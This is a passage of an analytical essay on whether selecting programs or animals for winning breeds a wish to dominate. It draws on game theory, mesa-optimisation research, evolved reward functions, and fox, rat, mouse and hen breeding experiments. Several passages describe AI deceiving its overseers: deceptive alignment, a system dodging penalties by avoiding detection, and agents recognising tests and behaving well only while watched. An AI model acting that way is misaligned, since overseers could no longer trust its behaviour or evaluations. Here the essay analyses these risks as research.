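Morgan and Steiglitz thought α was probably small in nature, where an animal's success depends on much more than one fight. In a genetic algorithm, the designer sets α, perhaps without realising. Overwriting the loser of each match with a copy of the winner makes α equal to 1.

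The size of the comparison group therefore matters more than the size of the whole population. Christian Hilbe studied an infinite population whose members interact and reproduce in random groups of N. His result, restated in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev, 2024), is that selection acts as if each payoff were reduced by 1/N of the two players' combined payoff. The act that takes 1 point from the actor and 3 from the other player then has a value of −1 + 4/N, which is positive only when N is below 4. In this respect, selection acts on a million programs sorted into pairs as it would on a population of two.

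Tournament selection, a standard method in genetic algorithms, barely rewards a program for harming an opponent. The algorithm picks a few programs at random and copies the one with the highest score, but those programs usually earned their scores against other opponents. When a program from a population of 1,000 enters a tournament of two, the chance that it meets the opponent it harmed is only 1 in 999.

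The copying method can still affect whether programs help each other. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2014), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, compared five methods in populations of 1,000 individuals that either cooperated or defected. A cooperator lost 1 point and gave its partner a larger benefit, B. The value r measured how much more often partners shared a strategy than they would by chance. When the algorithm copied individuals in proportion to their scores, cooperation spread if r exceeded 1/B, or 0.2 for a benefit of 5. When it copied them according to rank, r had to exceed 0.5 however large the benefit was.

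Ranking has this effect because it records who is ahead but not by how much, so a large gain for a partner counts no more than a small one. Tournaments of two had the same threshold. In tournaments of five, cooperators could invade a population of defectors when r was above 0.2, and defectors could invade a population of cooperators when r was below 0.8, so the two coexisted between those values.

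### Meeting the same rival again

If two programs meet only once, neither can retaliate later. In a single round of Axelrod's game, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. In a ten-round match, TIT FOR TAT can retaliate, so a program that always defects against it earns 14 points, while one that always cooperates earns 30.

| | Against TIT FOR TAT | Against a constant defector |
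|---|---|---|
| TIT FOR TAT gets | 30 | 9 |
| A constant defector gets | 14 | 10 |

If the breeder copies programs according to total points, TIT FOR TAT spreads once it makes up more than 1 in 17 of a large population. If the breeder copies whichever program wins the match, a program that always defects beats TIT FOR TAT by 14 to 9 and draws with other defectors. Defectors then take over, and both players in every match score 10 points instead of the 30 each they would get by cooperating. Axelrod scored the players he bred on points, and most of them reciprocated.

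Repetition encourages cooperation less if programs can count the rounds. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and then none in the round before, and so on back to the start. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium here. A single accidental defection can also send two TIT FOR TAT players into a long run of retaliation, which *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists among the strategy's known weaknesses. A designer who wants reciprocity to evolve should therefore hide which round is last and allow for some forgiveness.

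### Extortion

Repeated play also allows extortion, which looks more like dominance than fighting does. In 2012 William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that force a fixed relationship between the two players' scores, whatever the opponent does. Some of these are extortion strategies, which guarantee the player using them the larger share of any gain from cooperation.

One such strategy for Axelrod's payoffs bases each move only on the previous round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 7/26 if it alone defected and 1/2 if the opponent alone defected. It never cooperates after both defected. Mutual defection earns each player 1 point a round. Over a long match, the extortionist's average score exceeds 1 by exactly three times as much as the opponent's does.

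An opponent that always defects gets 1 point a round, as does the extortionist. If the opponent always cooperates, it gets about 1.91 and the extortionist gets about 3.73. The opponent therefore does best by giving in, even though every improvement in its own score puts it further behind. The extortionist consistently outscores an opponent that gives in, but it consists of four probabilities and is too simple to contain a wish to dominate.

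*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) examines how such strategies fare in an evolving population. Extortion does badly except in very small populations, because successful extortionists soon have to play each other. Each then tries to force the other into the smaller share, and both end up with 1 point a round, the same as two players who always defect.

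Selection favoured a group of strategies that Stewart and Plotkin call generous. A generous player cooperates with cooperators and punishes defection only mildly, so it never outscores its opponent. In their simulations, helping took 1 point from the helper and gave the other player 3, so mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points a round. One generous strategy makes an opponent lose 0.6 points for every point the generous player loses to the opponent's defections. If defections lower the generous player's score from 2 to 1, the opponent's score falls from 2 to 1.4, so the opponent wins the match but earns less than it would have by cooperating.

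Stewart and Plotkin calculated how firm a generous strategy must be to resist replacement by any other strategy when selection is weak. For strategies of Press and Dyson's type, the opponent must lose at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) of what the generous player loses, where N is the population size. This fraction is 0.8 in a population of three and falls towards 0.5 as the population grows. In a population of two, the opponent is the only competitor, so the fraction would be 1 and the strategy could not be generous.

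They also ran 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players that started out as extortionists, and on average these evolved towards generosity. When they allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, larger populations spent over 100 times as long near the firmer generous strategies as expected by chance. In very small populations, extortionists were common and generous players almost absent. In these simulations, a player's success depended on its average score against the whole population. A breeder who copied match winners would remove the disadvantage of extortion, because an extortionist never finishes a long match behind.

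Extortion can also succeed in large populations if extortionists spare each other. The paper *The Art of War* notes that Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found Press and Dyson's strategies generally unstable, but potentially effective if players could identify their opponents. Such recognition can evolve. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), Knight, Harper and colleagues bred strategies to do well in evolving populations and compared them with others, for a total of 164. The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes, sequences of moves that let copies recognise each other. The best invaders were strategies the researchers had trained to maximise total points.

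Another exception arises when the players come from separate populations. Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) that the population that evolves more slowly can extort the other, because extortionists no longer have to play each other and the faster population adapts by giving in. A breeder who kept attackers and defenders in separate populations, and updated one less often than the other, might produce extortion by accident.

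These results all come from particular sets of strategies and rules, which limits how far they generalise. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found no single strategy that did well in all the conditions. It is easier to predict the effect of comparing opponents directly than to predict which strategy will win.

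### The designer's choices

A designer can also score whole groups. If one member of a group gives up 1 point to make another lose 3, the group loses 4, so a group score discourages the attack even when scoring members by their margin over each other would favour it. Poultry breeders have used the same idea to get hens that don't injure their cagemates. But if the victim belongs to a competing group, the attacker's group loses 1 point and the rival group loses 3, so the attacker's group improves its margin by 2.

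| Choice | Favours aggression | Favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| What the score counts | Margin over rivals, or matches won | The program's own total |
| Who competes for each place | The two programs that just fought | A large population with many different opponents |
| Whose score decides | The individual's, or the group's when groups compete | The group's, for conduct between its members |
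| Number of encounters | One, or a number that programs can count | Many, with no predictable end |
| Cost of conflict | Less than the prize | Much more than the prize, if the score includes it |

These choices interact, so changing one of them may have little effect. More encounters don't help if the breeder still copies whoever wins the match, as the ten-round example showed. Larger penalties for injury don't help if only the margin counts. A large population gives less protection if its members can recognise their own copies, or if one program can block all its rivals at once.

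A breeder who set out to reward dominance would probably end up with most of the settings that favour aggression. The obvious design is a knockout tournament, in which two programs meet once, the winner goes through and the algorithm deletes the loser. Fighting carries no penalty unless the damage lasts into the next match. The breeder could encourage restraint by scoring total resources over repeated matches with many opponents, but that would reward dominance only when it brought in more resources.

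## Whether selection for winning instils a wish to dominate

Selection through knockout tournaments would probably produce aggressive programs, but their victories wouldn't show why they attack. Anyone who expects such selection to produce a will to dominate has to explain why the motive would come with the behaviour.

### Three controllers with the same score

Consider an invented example. Two programs compete on a strip of 20 squares. Each square grows one unit of food, and a program can eat only from squares it holds. Both start with 4 squares, and the breeder scores a program by how many it holds at the end. Breeding has produced three kinds of controller:

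- The reflex pushes whatever is near it and predicts nothing.
- The food planner predicts the results of its actions and chooses those that bring it the most food. It takes land because it can't eat otherwise.
- The control planner predicts results equally well, but chooses the actions that leave its rival with the fewest squares to stand on.

Against the same opponent, all three finish with 12 squares and 12 units of food. The covariance between motive and number of copies in the Price equation is then zero, so only luck changes the proportion of each kind. If the population starts with a third of each kind and no mutation turns one into another, each kind has a one-in-three chance of eventually taking over. A breeder who repeated the run could get the same scores from a population with a different motive or no motive.

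The controllers behave differently once the arena changes. If the breeder adds a store that holds more food than any program can eat, the food planner goes to the store and stops taking land. The control planner keeps driving its rival back, and the reflex pushes the rival only when it comes near. If the breeder instead removes the rival and keeps food scarce, the food planner spreads over all 20 squares and the reflex pushes against rocks. The control planner has no reason to act because it has no rival to restrict.

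### Having a purpose and having a goal

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what its designer optimised it to do, from its goal, if it has one. For example, a bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, but it isn't trying to do so. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. By this definition the two planners are optimisers and the reflex is not, although all three have the same purpose.

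When training or breeding produces an optimiser, there are two objectives to keep track of. Hubinger and colleagues call the breeder's the base objective and the program's own the mesa-objective, and they relate the two as follows:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the program's parameters (its genes, in a genetic algorithm), and π_θ is the behaviour they produce. The first expression describes a breeder who chooses the parameters whose behaviour does best by the base objective, O_base. The second describes a program that chooses the best behaviour by its own objective, O_mesa. The program's objective affects the breeder's choice only through behaviour, so two objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training do equally well by O_base.

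More careful observation doesn't necessarily help. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a room where the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp comes on ten seconds later. The designer rewards light. The delay provides enough evidence to identify the right objective, because the reward comes when the lamp turns on and not when the button is pressed. But an agent that values button presses and one that values light will both press the button as often as they can, so selection on their behaviour can't distinguish them.

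Alex Turner argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that reward doesn't specify an agent's goal. His point applies even more strongly to fitness, because many bred programs never receive any information about their fitness.

A bred program may still have a will to dominate, but winning isn't enough to establish that it does. Real networks are also likely to be less tidy than the framework. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimiser" has no precise general definition and that checking whether a given network is one would be hard. A network could easily run on reflexes most of the time and plan a little when those fail.

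### What could break the tie

Selection can favour one controller over another only if they behave differently in at least some training matches. Suppose the breeder adds the food store to one match in four. In those matches the control planner still ends with 12 squares, the food planner keeps the 4 it started with, and the reflex gets 8 by pushing a rival that visits the store. Fighting leaves less time to eat, so the food planner eats 20 units, the reflex 16 and the control planner 14.

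| | Land in an ordinary match | Land with the store | Average land | Average food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 12 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Food planner | 12 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Control planner | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12.5 |

If the breeder scores land, the control planner now has an advantage. If programs are copied in proportion to their scores, control planners would grow from 1% of a population otherwise made up of food planners to half in about 25 generations. If the breeder scores food, the food planner wins. Variety in training therefore tends to bring a program's goals closer to whatever the breeder scores. This is reassuring when the breeder scores food, but a breeder who scores dominance in many different situations, including ones where it brings no other benefit, has created close to ideal conditions for a will to dominate.

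Even then, other goals could survive. A planner that valued land for its own sake would also hold 12 squares in both arenas, but it might let a rival live on them if sharing were possible. A food planner that understood the breeding process might hold land in every match because it wanted future programs to share its goal and expected landholders to be the ones copied. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of strategy deceptive alignment. No amount of variety in the scored matches would expose it, but it requires far more understanding than a simple evolved program has.

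Variety also makes planning itself more worthwhile. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which N situations each need a completely different response. Breeding can supply P bits of search in total, where one bit cuts the remaining options in half. A program can also do x bits of search for itself in each situation, but producing such a program uses up f(x) of the breeding. The search applied to each situation is then:

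(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose breeding supplies a total of P = 100 bits, a program can do at most 10 bits of its own search, and each of those bits takes 10 bits of breeding to produce. With 5 situations, breeding that goes entirely into reflexes supplies 20 bits for each, while a full planner gets 10. With 50 situations, the reflexes get 2 bits each and the planner still gets 10. So breeding favours reflexes in a single unchanging arena and planners across a large range of arenas. Rivals may also push breeding towards planners. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system that has to predict people, who often act as optimisers, might reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. A system that has to predict a rival that plans could presumably do the same.

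Planners do worse if the breeder deducts points for their computing time. With a deduction of half a point, the reflex wins in ordinary matches by 12 to 11.5. In the mixed matches scored on land, the control planner still beats the reflex by 11.5 to 11, but it would lose if the deduction were more than a point.

Among planners, though, selection could favour a built-in wish for control if planning takes a lot of computation. The food planner has to work out each time that driving off a rival will let it hold land and that holding land will let it eat. The control planner skips part of that calculation. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to realise that an injury now might slightly reduce its chance of having children twenty years later. The child needs much less computation if evolution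 makes stubbed toes hurt. Similarly, if control reliably leads to food, a program with control as its goal may do better than one that has to work out each time why control is useful.

This seems to be the best reason to expect a wish to dominate even when nobody rewards dominance. It depends on control fairly consistently improving whatever the breeder scores. If control helped in half the arenas and hurt in the rest, a program that always liked it would lose that advantage.

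A genetic algorithm can select only traits that mutation has already produced. Changing one bit can create a reflex to push, but a planner needs a way to predict results, a way to compare plans and a goal, and these may be of little use separately. Suppose each of the three requires a one-in-a-thousand mutation, and having only one or two of them would ruin the program. All three would then appear together in one offspring in a billion, or about once in a million generations of 1,000 programs. If each part is useful by itself, evolution can produce a planner much faster. Once a planner exists, switching its goal from food to control could be a small change.

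The goal that selection produces most easily may also be simpler than dominance. To value control over others, a program has to represent other agents and what they can do. A program that only aimed to keep moving objects away would need to represent much less, and would still drive off rivals. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that values the act of sweeping, so it scatters dust over a clean floor in order to sweep again. A program selected for dominance might likewise value chasing, and let a beaten rival return in order to chase it again.

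### Human evolution as a precedent

People who expect AI to end up with goals its designers didn't choose often point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies, but the humans it produced care about food, sex, friends and status, and few care about gene frequencies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has used this history to argue that an AI's abilities could suddenly grow while its good behaviour failed to carry over to new situations. Early humans ate and mated in ways that spread their genes, but once their descendants could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

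*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* draws the opposite lesson. It measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and puts humans more than four orders of magnitude above a typical great ape. If intelligence regularly turned animals against reproduction, it argues, archaeologists should have found the ruins of intelligent species that stopped having children, and they haven't. On this view, people's use of contraception doesn't matter, because evolution's solution had many parts and the overall result was an enormous success.

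A critic replied in the comments that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not a large total number of genes. The critic imagined a gene that helps its carriers but makes every member of the species reproduce a little less. For example, suppose a population is just replacing itself, carriers always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, and the gene lowers everyone's reproduction by 30% once all have it. The gene still spreads to everyone, and each individual then leaves 0.77 offspring (1.1 × 0.7), so the population shrinks. The essay's defence was that selection between larger groups can work against such genes. The critic answered that most selection takes place within a species.

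In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, the dialogue that followed, the critic stressed that people often know how they could spread their genes more and choose not to. The critic has the stronger case if the question is what people want, because the size of the human population is very weak evidence of that. But the essay is right that a mismatch between goal and score can persist without ruining the score. A breeder could likewise produce programs that dominate every match for thousands of generations while caring about something else.

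Human evolution therefore shows that selection can produce real motives and that those motives can differ from what selection favours. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. Hubinger and colleagues note that plants, which are also products of selection, follow evolved rules without trying to achieve anything. They also call their own comparison with evolution an evocative analogy and warn that it wouldn't survive close scrutiny.

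The AI researcher Quintin Pope has objected that evolution is a poor model of how people train AI. Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and its sources of pleasure and pain, and each person learns the rest from experience, whereas ordinary training adjusts a network's connections directly. His objection is much weaker when a genetic algorithm breeds agents that then learn during their lives. This process has the same two levels as human evolution, so humans are a better precedent for these agents than for a chatbot.

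### Byrnes's case for expecting ruthless AI

Humans also evolved affection and guilt, and some researchers doubt that AI will develop anything similar. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that artificial superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its goals, unless researchers invent a way to prevent it.

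Byrnes argues that an AI that could found a company and run it for years can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds good ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, which he believes accounts for almost everything that large language models can do. Since they learned from people, and most people aren't ruthless, they aren't ruthless by default either. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which an AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work this way and will use any means that scores well. If their designers penalise lying, they learn to avoid getting caught. Byrnes thinks imitation can't take AI far beyond human knowledge, so superintelligence will have to rely on consequentialism.

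Programs bred from random strings have no humans to imitate, so they lack even the protection that Byrnes thinks imitation gives language models. But he uses "ruthlessness" to mean indifference to other people's welfare and to norms, and an indifferent program need not want to control anyone. The food planner is already ruthless in this sense, since it will push a rival off its last square to get one more unit of food but ignore the same rival when it can get food without pushing. If Byrnes is right, we should expect more programs like the food planner, but his argument gives no particular reason to expect the control planner.

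Several commenters thought Byrnes had overlooked ways ruthlessness can fail. One pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue wouldn't sacrifice a pawn to save humanity but also wouldn't blackmail its opponent, because it considered only the board. Byrnes accepted that narrow systems can be safe in this way, but expected people to build broader ones. Another suggested that other agents would recognise ruthless AIs and refuse to deal with them. Byrnes replied that a smart ruthless AI would cooperate for as long as that benefited it, and that he expected every superintelligence to be ruthless anyway. A third thought that training an AI to have a good character, and continuing that training as it learns, would more likely than not keep it decent. Byrnes expected long periods of independent learning to weaken whatever the AI had absorbed from people.

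The objection most relevant to breeding was that humans became decent because selection favoured those who seemed to be good allies. The commenter argued that faking friendship takes effort and people are good at detecting it, so caring about one's friends is often the more successful strategy. If so, similar selection could produce AI that cares about others.

Byrnes answered with what he calls the strategy-stealing argument. A clever enough person who wanted only grandchildren could copy anything that worked for people who fall in love, and so have at least as many grandchildren as they do. He admitted that human evolution seems to contradict this, since people did evolve love. He argued that evolution had no way to build a direct desire for grandchildren into a brain, and that humans don't plan well enough to make good use of one.

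The same argument applies to a desire for control. A brilliant food planner could copy anything the control planner does when that helps it get food, so a liking for control gives no advantage among brilliant planners. A very simple program can't have such a desire. Programs between those extremes can pursue control but can't reliably work out when it helps, and humans may well be in the same position. If Byrnes is right about strategy-stealing, a wish to dominate is most likely to evolve through the usefulness of control in that middle range.

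Byrnes also thought that how selection shapes an AI's reward function was irrelevant to normal practice, because engineers write the reward function instead of searching for one blindly as evolution did. This is a fair description of most reinforcement learning, but some researchers have used blind search to find reward functions.

### Evolving the reward itself

The most direct way to evolve a motive is to let the genes specify what an agent finds rewarding, as Ackley and Littman did in 1991. In their simulation, populations that combined evolution with learning lasted longer than populations with only one.

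Singh and colleagues showed in 2010 how this process can make an agent value a means for its own sake. They searched for the reward function that gave simulated animals the highest fitness, measured only by food eaten. The food was in boxes that the animals had to learn to open. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each animal's life. The best reward function still rewarded the animals for opening boxes during that time, because practising on empty boxes let them eat as soon as food appeared.

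A will to dominate could evolve in the same way. If young programs met rivals before there was anything to compete for, a reward for controlling those rivals might help them practise for later contests. They would then seek control even when it brought no food, although the breeder had scored them only on food. This extrapolates from boxes to rivals, but it requires no new mechanism.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, applied the idea to groups. They kept a population of 50 agents and put five at a time into games of 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to remove waste from the water supply, for which they got no reward. In Harvest, apples grew back only near other apples, so quick picking left less for everyone. An agent could also tag another, in which case the tagger lost 1 point and the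 victim lost 50.

Each agent learned from its own points plus an internal reward. The genes were the weights of a very small neural network, which calculated the internal reward from how well every player had recently done. The internal reward could thus evolve to rise with other agents' success, fall with it or ignore it. Fitness counted only the points from the game, so an internal reward could spread only through its effect on behaviour.

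When each agent had its own reward network and met random opponents, evolution produced selfish rewards. Agents with no internal reward ended up with a total of about 0 at Cleanup and earned about 400 at Harvest. The agents with selfish rewards did no better at Cleanup and only moderately better at Harvest.

Wang and colleagues then tried two other arrangements. The first grouped cooperative agents together, which gave very good results only when the agents also had evolved reward networks. The second gave all five players in a game the same reward network and scored that network by the group's total, while still scoring the rest of each agent by its own points. It did equally well with random opponents. In Cleanup, the successful shared networks seemed mainly to reward agents when others got apples. In Harvest, they evolved a more complicated pattern, and the agents tagged each other less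 than agents with individual networks did.

The breeder's choice of what to score, and whose results to count, can change what agents value as well as what they do. The experiment is good evidence for this because the researchers could inspect the evolved rewards directly. It doesn't show that competition produces a wish to dominate, because selfish agents may not care how others fare. The agents could also see each other's rewards perfectly, which made it unusually easy for them to evolve to value each other's success.

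A breeder who wanted dominance could use almost the same design. Suppose an agent's internal reward is its own food plus w times its rival's food, and the genes set w. An attack that reduces the agent's food by 1 and its rival's by 3 then changes the agent's internal reward by −1 − 3w, which is positive if w is below −1/3. If the breeder scores agents by how much more food they get than their rivals, the attack adds 2 to fitness, so selection favours agents with w below −1/3. If the breeder scores each agent's own food, the attack lowers fitness, so selection favours agents with w above −1/3.

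Selection in this arena determines whether w ends up above or below −1/3, but not how far from it. Agents with w = −0.5 and w = −5 make the same attacks and have the same fitness, so w can drift from one value to the other. If an attack took 10 from the attacker and still only 3 from the rival, the agent with w = −5 would attack and the agent with w = −0.5 would refuse. A breeder therefore couldn't tell from the scores whether the agents had a mild dislike of rivals or an obsession with harming them.

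To breed a desire for control specifically, the designer could replace the rival's food in this formula with the number of squares the rival can reach. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* is a partial precedent because it evolved rewards with an opponent present, but its game was Pong, where winning gives a player no lasting control over anyone.

### Telling reflex, means and drive apart

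A tester can try to identify the controllers by changing the arena, as in the earlier gate and switch example. The table below lists more changes, on the assumption that the programs can learn about a new arena and that each unit of time spent on a rival means one less unit of food.

| Change to the arena | Reflex | Control as a means to food | Drive to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food is plentiful and will clearly last | Pushes rivals that come near | Leaves rivals alone | Keeps restricting rivals |
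| Pushing fails, but a lever shuts rivals out | Keeps pushing, or gives up | Uses the lever only while food is scarce | Uses the lever even when food is plentiful |
| Giving way earns more food than winning | Keeps pushing | Gives way | Keeps restricting rivals unless the cost is too high |
| The rival is gone for good | Pushes other objects, or stops | Gathers food | Looks for another rival, or stops |

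A single result can mislead. A program that ignores the lever may want control but not understand levers, so the tester should first check that it will use one to get food. A program that keeps shutting a rival out when food is plentiful may be afraid of attack. To check, the tester could put the rival behind a barrier that only the program can open. A frightened program should leave the barrier shut, whereas one with a drive to control might open it to get at the rival.

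The third change also lets the tester measure how strong a drive is. In the invented arena with the food store, the control planner ate 14 units and the food planner ate 20, so the control planner gave up 6 units to keep its rival off 8 more squares. Increasing the amount of food it must give up until it stops would show how much it values control relative to food. A reflex doesn't change with the amount of food lost, and an agent that wants control only as a means won't give up any food for control that brings it no food.

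A more revealing test is possible if the agents learn during their lives. Wang and colleagues kept the reward network separate from the network that chose actions, and paired each reward network with many different players. A tester could similarly keep an agent's evolved reward, erase everything the agent had learned, and let it start again in an arena where controlling others brings no food. The erasure would remove any learned habit of dominating. If the agent learned to dominate again, its internal reward must favour control or something that still accompanies control in the new arena.

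Reading the reward directly would be quicker, but it isn't always easy. In Wang and colleagues' evolved networks, the weights closest to the output were fairly easy to interpret, but those in the first layer took more or less arbitrary positive values because they were under little selection pressure. If an agent had no separate reward network, the tester would have to examine the whole network to find out whether it searches for plans and what it searches for.

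All the behavioural tests also depend on the agent not trying to pass them. A bred controller with a few hundred weights won't recognise that it is being tested. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to consider what its overseers are looking for and behave accordingly, and he says that even today's language models sometimes recognise when someone is evaluating them. If such a system behaved calmly in an arena full of free food, that would be weak evidence that it had no wish to dominate.

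## What breeding for aggression and dominance did to animals

Animal breeders have tried a version of this experiment by selecting foxes, rats, mice and chickens for aggression, tameness or dominance. Researchers have tested some of the offspring in situations that didn't affect which animals were bred.

The breeder's equation predicts how fast a trait changes under this kind of selection:

R = h²S

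S is the selection differential, or how far the chosen parents exceed the population average. h² is the heritability, or the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. R is the response, or the change in the average from one generation to the next.

Suppose the rats in a colony attack an intruder 20 times on average during a test, and the breeder mates only rats that average 30. If the heritability is 0.3, the next generation should average 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 23 attacks. The parents' other seven extra attacks came from things their young don't inherit, such as luck, age and mood. At the same rate, ten generations would bring the average to 50. Genetic algorithms copy code almost exactly, but if a program scored well partly because it drew weak opponents, its copies don't inherit that part of its advantage.

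### Foxes and rats

The best-known experiment began in Novosibirsk in 1959. According to Dugatkin's *The silver fox domestication experiment* (2018), the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev wanted to know how wolves became dogs, and used silver foxes in their place. He and Lyudmila Trut, who later led the project, judged farm foxes by how they reacted to people. *Human Social Evolution* reports that most of the original foxes were aggressive, fearful or both, and that about the tamest 10% of each generation were bred. Within ten generations, according to *The Scientist*, the foxes were seeking out people and licking their hands and faces.

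Belyaev and Trut also bred a line from the most aggressive foxes. *Fear and Foxes* reports that after more than 50 generations, the two lines differ clearly in behaviour and genes, and the tame foxes have less ACTH, a stress-related hormone, in their blood.

Breeding foxes for tameness changed their stress hormone levels as well as their behavior around people. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison between ordinary farm foxes and the offspring of foxes bred for tameness for over 30 generations. The offspring of the tame foxes ate more readily with a person present, and had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol before and after being caught and restrained. The groups were small, with at most 19 foxes in each. All the tests involved people, so they don't show how tame foxes treat other foxes.

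A parallel experiment with rats does provide such a test. In the 1970s, researchers at the same institute started breeding wild gray rats for their reaction to a gloved hand, scored from −4 (most hostile) to +4 (friendliest). After about 70 generations, the tame line averaged +3.1 and the aggressive line −3.3. Ordinary Wistar laboratory rats scored +1.4.

In *Phenotypic differences in behavior, physiology and neurochemistry between rats selected for tameness* (2008), Albert, Shchepina and colleagues had foster mothers raise pups and found that maternal care after birth didn't explain the difference between the two lines. The tame rats also explored more, showed fewer signs of anxiety and had less of the stress hormone corticosterone. A later comparison found no difference in this hormone between the two lines, but both had less of it than unselected wild rats, so part of the change may come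 from 70 generations in cages.

The researchers then tested the rats on each other by putting an unfamiliar Wistar male into the home cage of a male from each line for five minutes. They did the same with males only three generations removed from the wild. Tame males took longer to attack and attacked less. But males from the aggressive line attacked no more than the unselected males, and perhaps slightly less.

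So breeding rats to attack a human hand hadn't made them more aggressive towards each other than wild rats are, while breeding them to tolerate the hand had made them less aggressive. With only eight to ten residents per group, the test could have missed a modest increase. But a plausible explanation for the asymmetry is that a rat attacks a hand mainly out of fear. Breeders who thought they were selecting for aggression in general may have been selecting largely for fear of people. The tame rats could still fight, and when the intruder came from the aggressive line, tame residents responded about as aggressively as aggressive ones.

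### Mice that attack quickly

Biologists at the University of Groningen selected house mice directly on how quickly a male attacked another male. They bred one line from fast attackers and another from slow ones. The score was the time before the attack, so it didn't measure whether the mouse won or what it gained by attacking.

Later tests suggested that the fast attackers were also more rigid when they weren't fighting. They tended to form routines and keep following them after something in a familiar maze changed, while slow attackers adjusted faster. A mouse that wanted control over others would presumably do better if it noticed when circumstances changed. The fast attackers seem closer to the reflex in the strip of 20 squares than to either of the planners, though a mouse can have both strong habits and strong motives.

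Mice bred for tameness show why breeding experiments need an unselected group. *Combined change of behavioral traits for domestication and gene‐networks in mice* followed mice selected for active tameness, meaning a willingness to approach a human hand. After the ninth generation, they generally scored higher than unselected mice on approaching the hand, accepting its touch and staying on it. But the unselected mice had also changed over the generations, so comparing the selected mice only with their ancestors would have made changes that happened without selection look like its effects.

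### Why the average hen can't become more dominant

Craig, Ortman and Guhl (1965) reported the experiment closest to the question of breeding for dominance. They tested chickens' social dominance in contests between birds that hadn't met before, and bred separate lines for high and low ability to win. The high lines came to beat the low lines in most contests. Fuller and Hahn (1976) cite the work as evidence that genes influence social status.

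A breeder can't raise the average dominance of a flock. Ten hens form 45 pairs, so if every pair has one winner, the hens average 4.5 wins each. Suppose the breeder keeps only hens that average 7 wins, and the heritability is 0.3. The breeder's equation predicts that their daughters will average 4.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 5.25 wins. But ten daughters that meet only each other still share 45 wins, so they average 4.5, the same as their mothers' generation.

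The prediction fails because a hen's score depends on her opponents' genes as well as her own genes and circumstances. When a gene gives its carrier one more win, another hen gets one more loss, so the total number of wins doesn't change. The improvement would show if the daughters competed against hens from the original stock. They should win 5.25 out of 9 of those contests, or about 58%.

Fighting ability and aggressiveness can both rise across a flock, because neither its total strength nor its number of pecks is fixed. After many generations, the average hen could be much stronger and peck twice as often while still winning half her contests. Similarly, when a genetic algorithm plays its programs against each other, their average win rate is 50% in every generation. A breeder who watched only that figure would see no change, however aggressive the programs had become. To detect the change,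 the breeder would have to count attacks or keep some early programs as opponents for later ones.

### Muir's hens

Hens crowded into cages often peck each other, sometimes to death, so egg producers usually trim the hens' beaks. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir of Purdue University began trying to breed hens that could live together with intact beaks. As Muir (1996) explains in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, he housed hens that had the same father in a shared cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole, instead of choosing the best individuals. The cages held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, and he selected families for survival and egg production.

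| Hens in shared cages | At first | By generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

The death rate in the first column is for generation 2. By generation 6, it was about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone, with no cagemates to peck them. Muir was most surprised by how fast survival improved, with most of the gain coming by the third generation.

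Much of the increase in eggs came from hens living longer. If they had survived for 348 days but laid at the old rate of 0.52 eggs a day, each would have produced about 181 eggs. Longer survival therefore accounts for about 90 of the 146 extra eggs, and the faster laying rate accounts for most of the rest.

These figures could also reflect improving conditions in the shared cages over the years. A second experiment is more convincing because it compared different stocks under the same conditions. In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) describe three stocks, all with intact beaks: Muir's selected hens, the unselected line they came from, and a commercial strain. According to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (2014), the commercial strain had the same origin, but its breeders had spent another 20 years selecting for productivity in single-bird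 cages.

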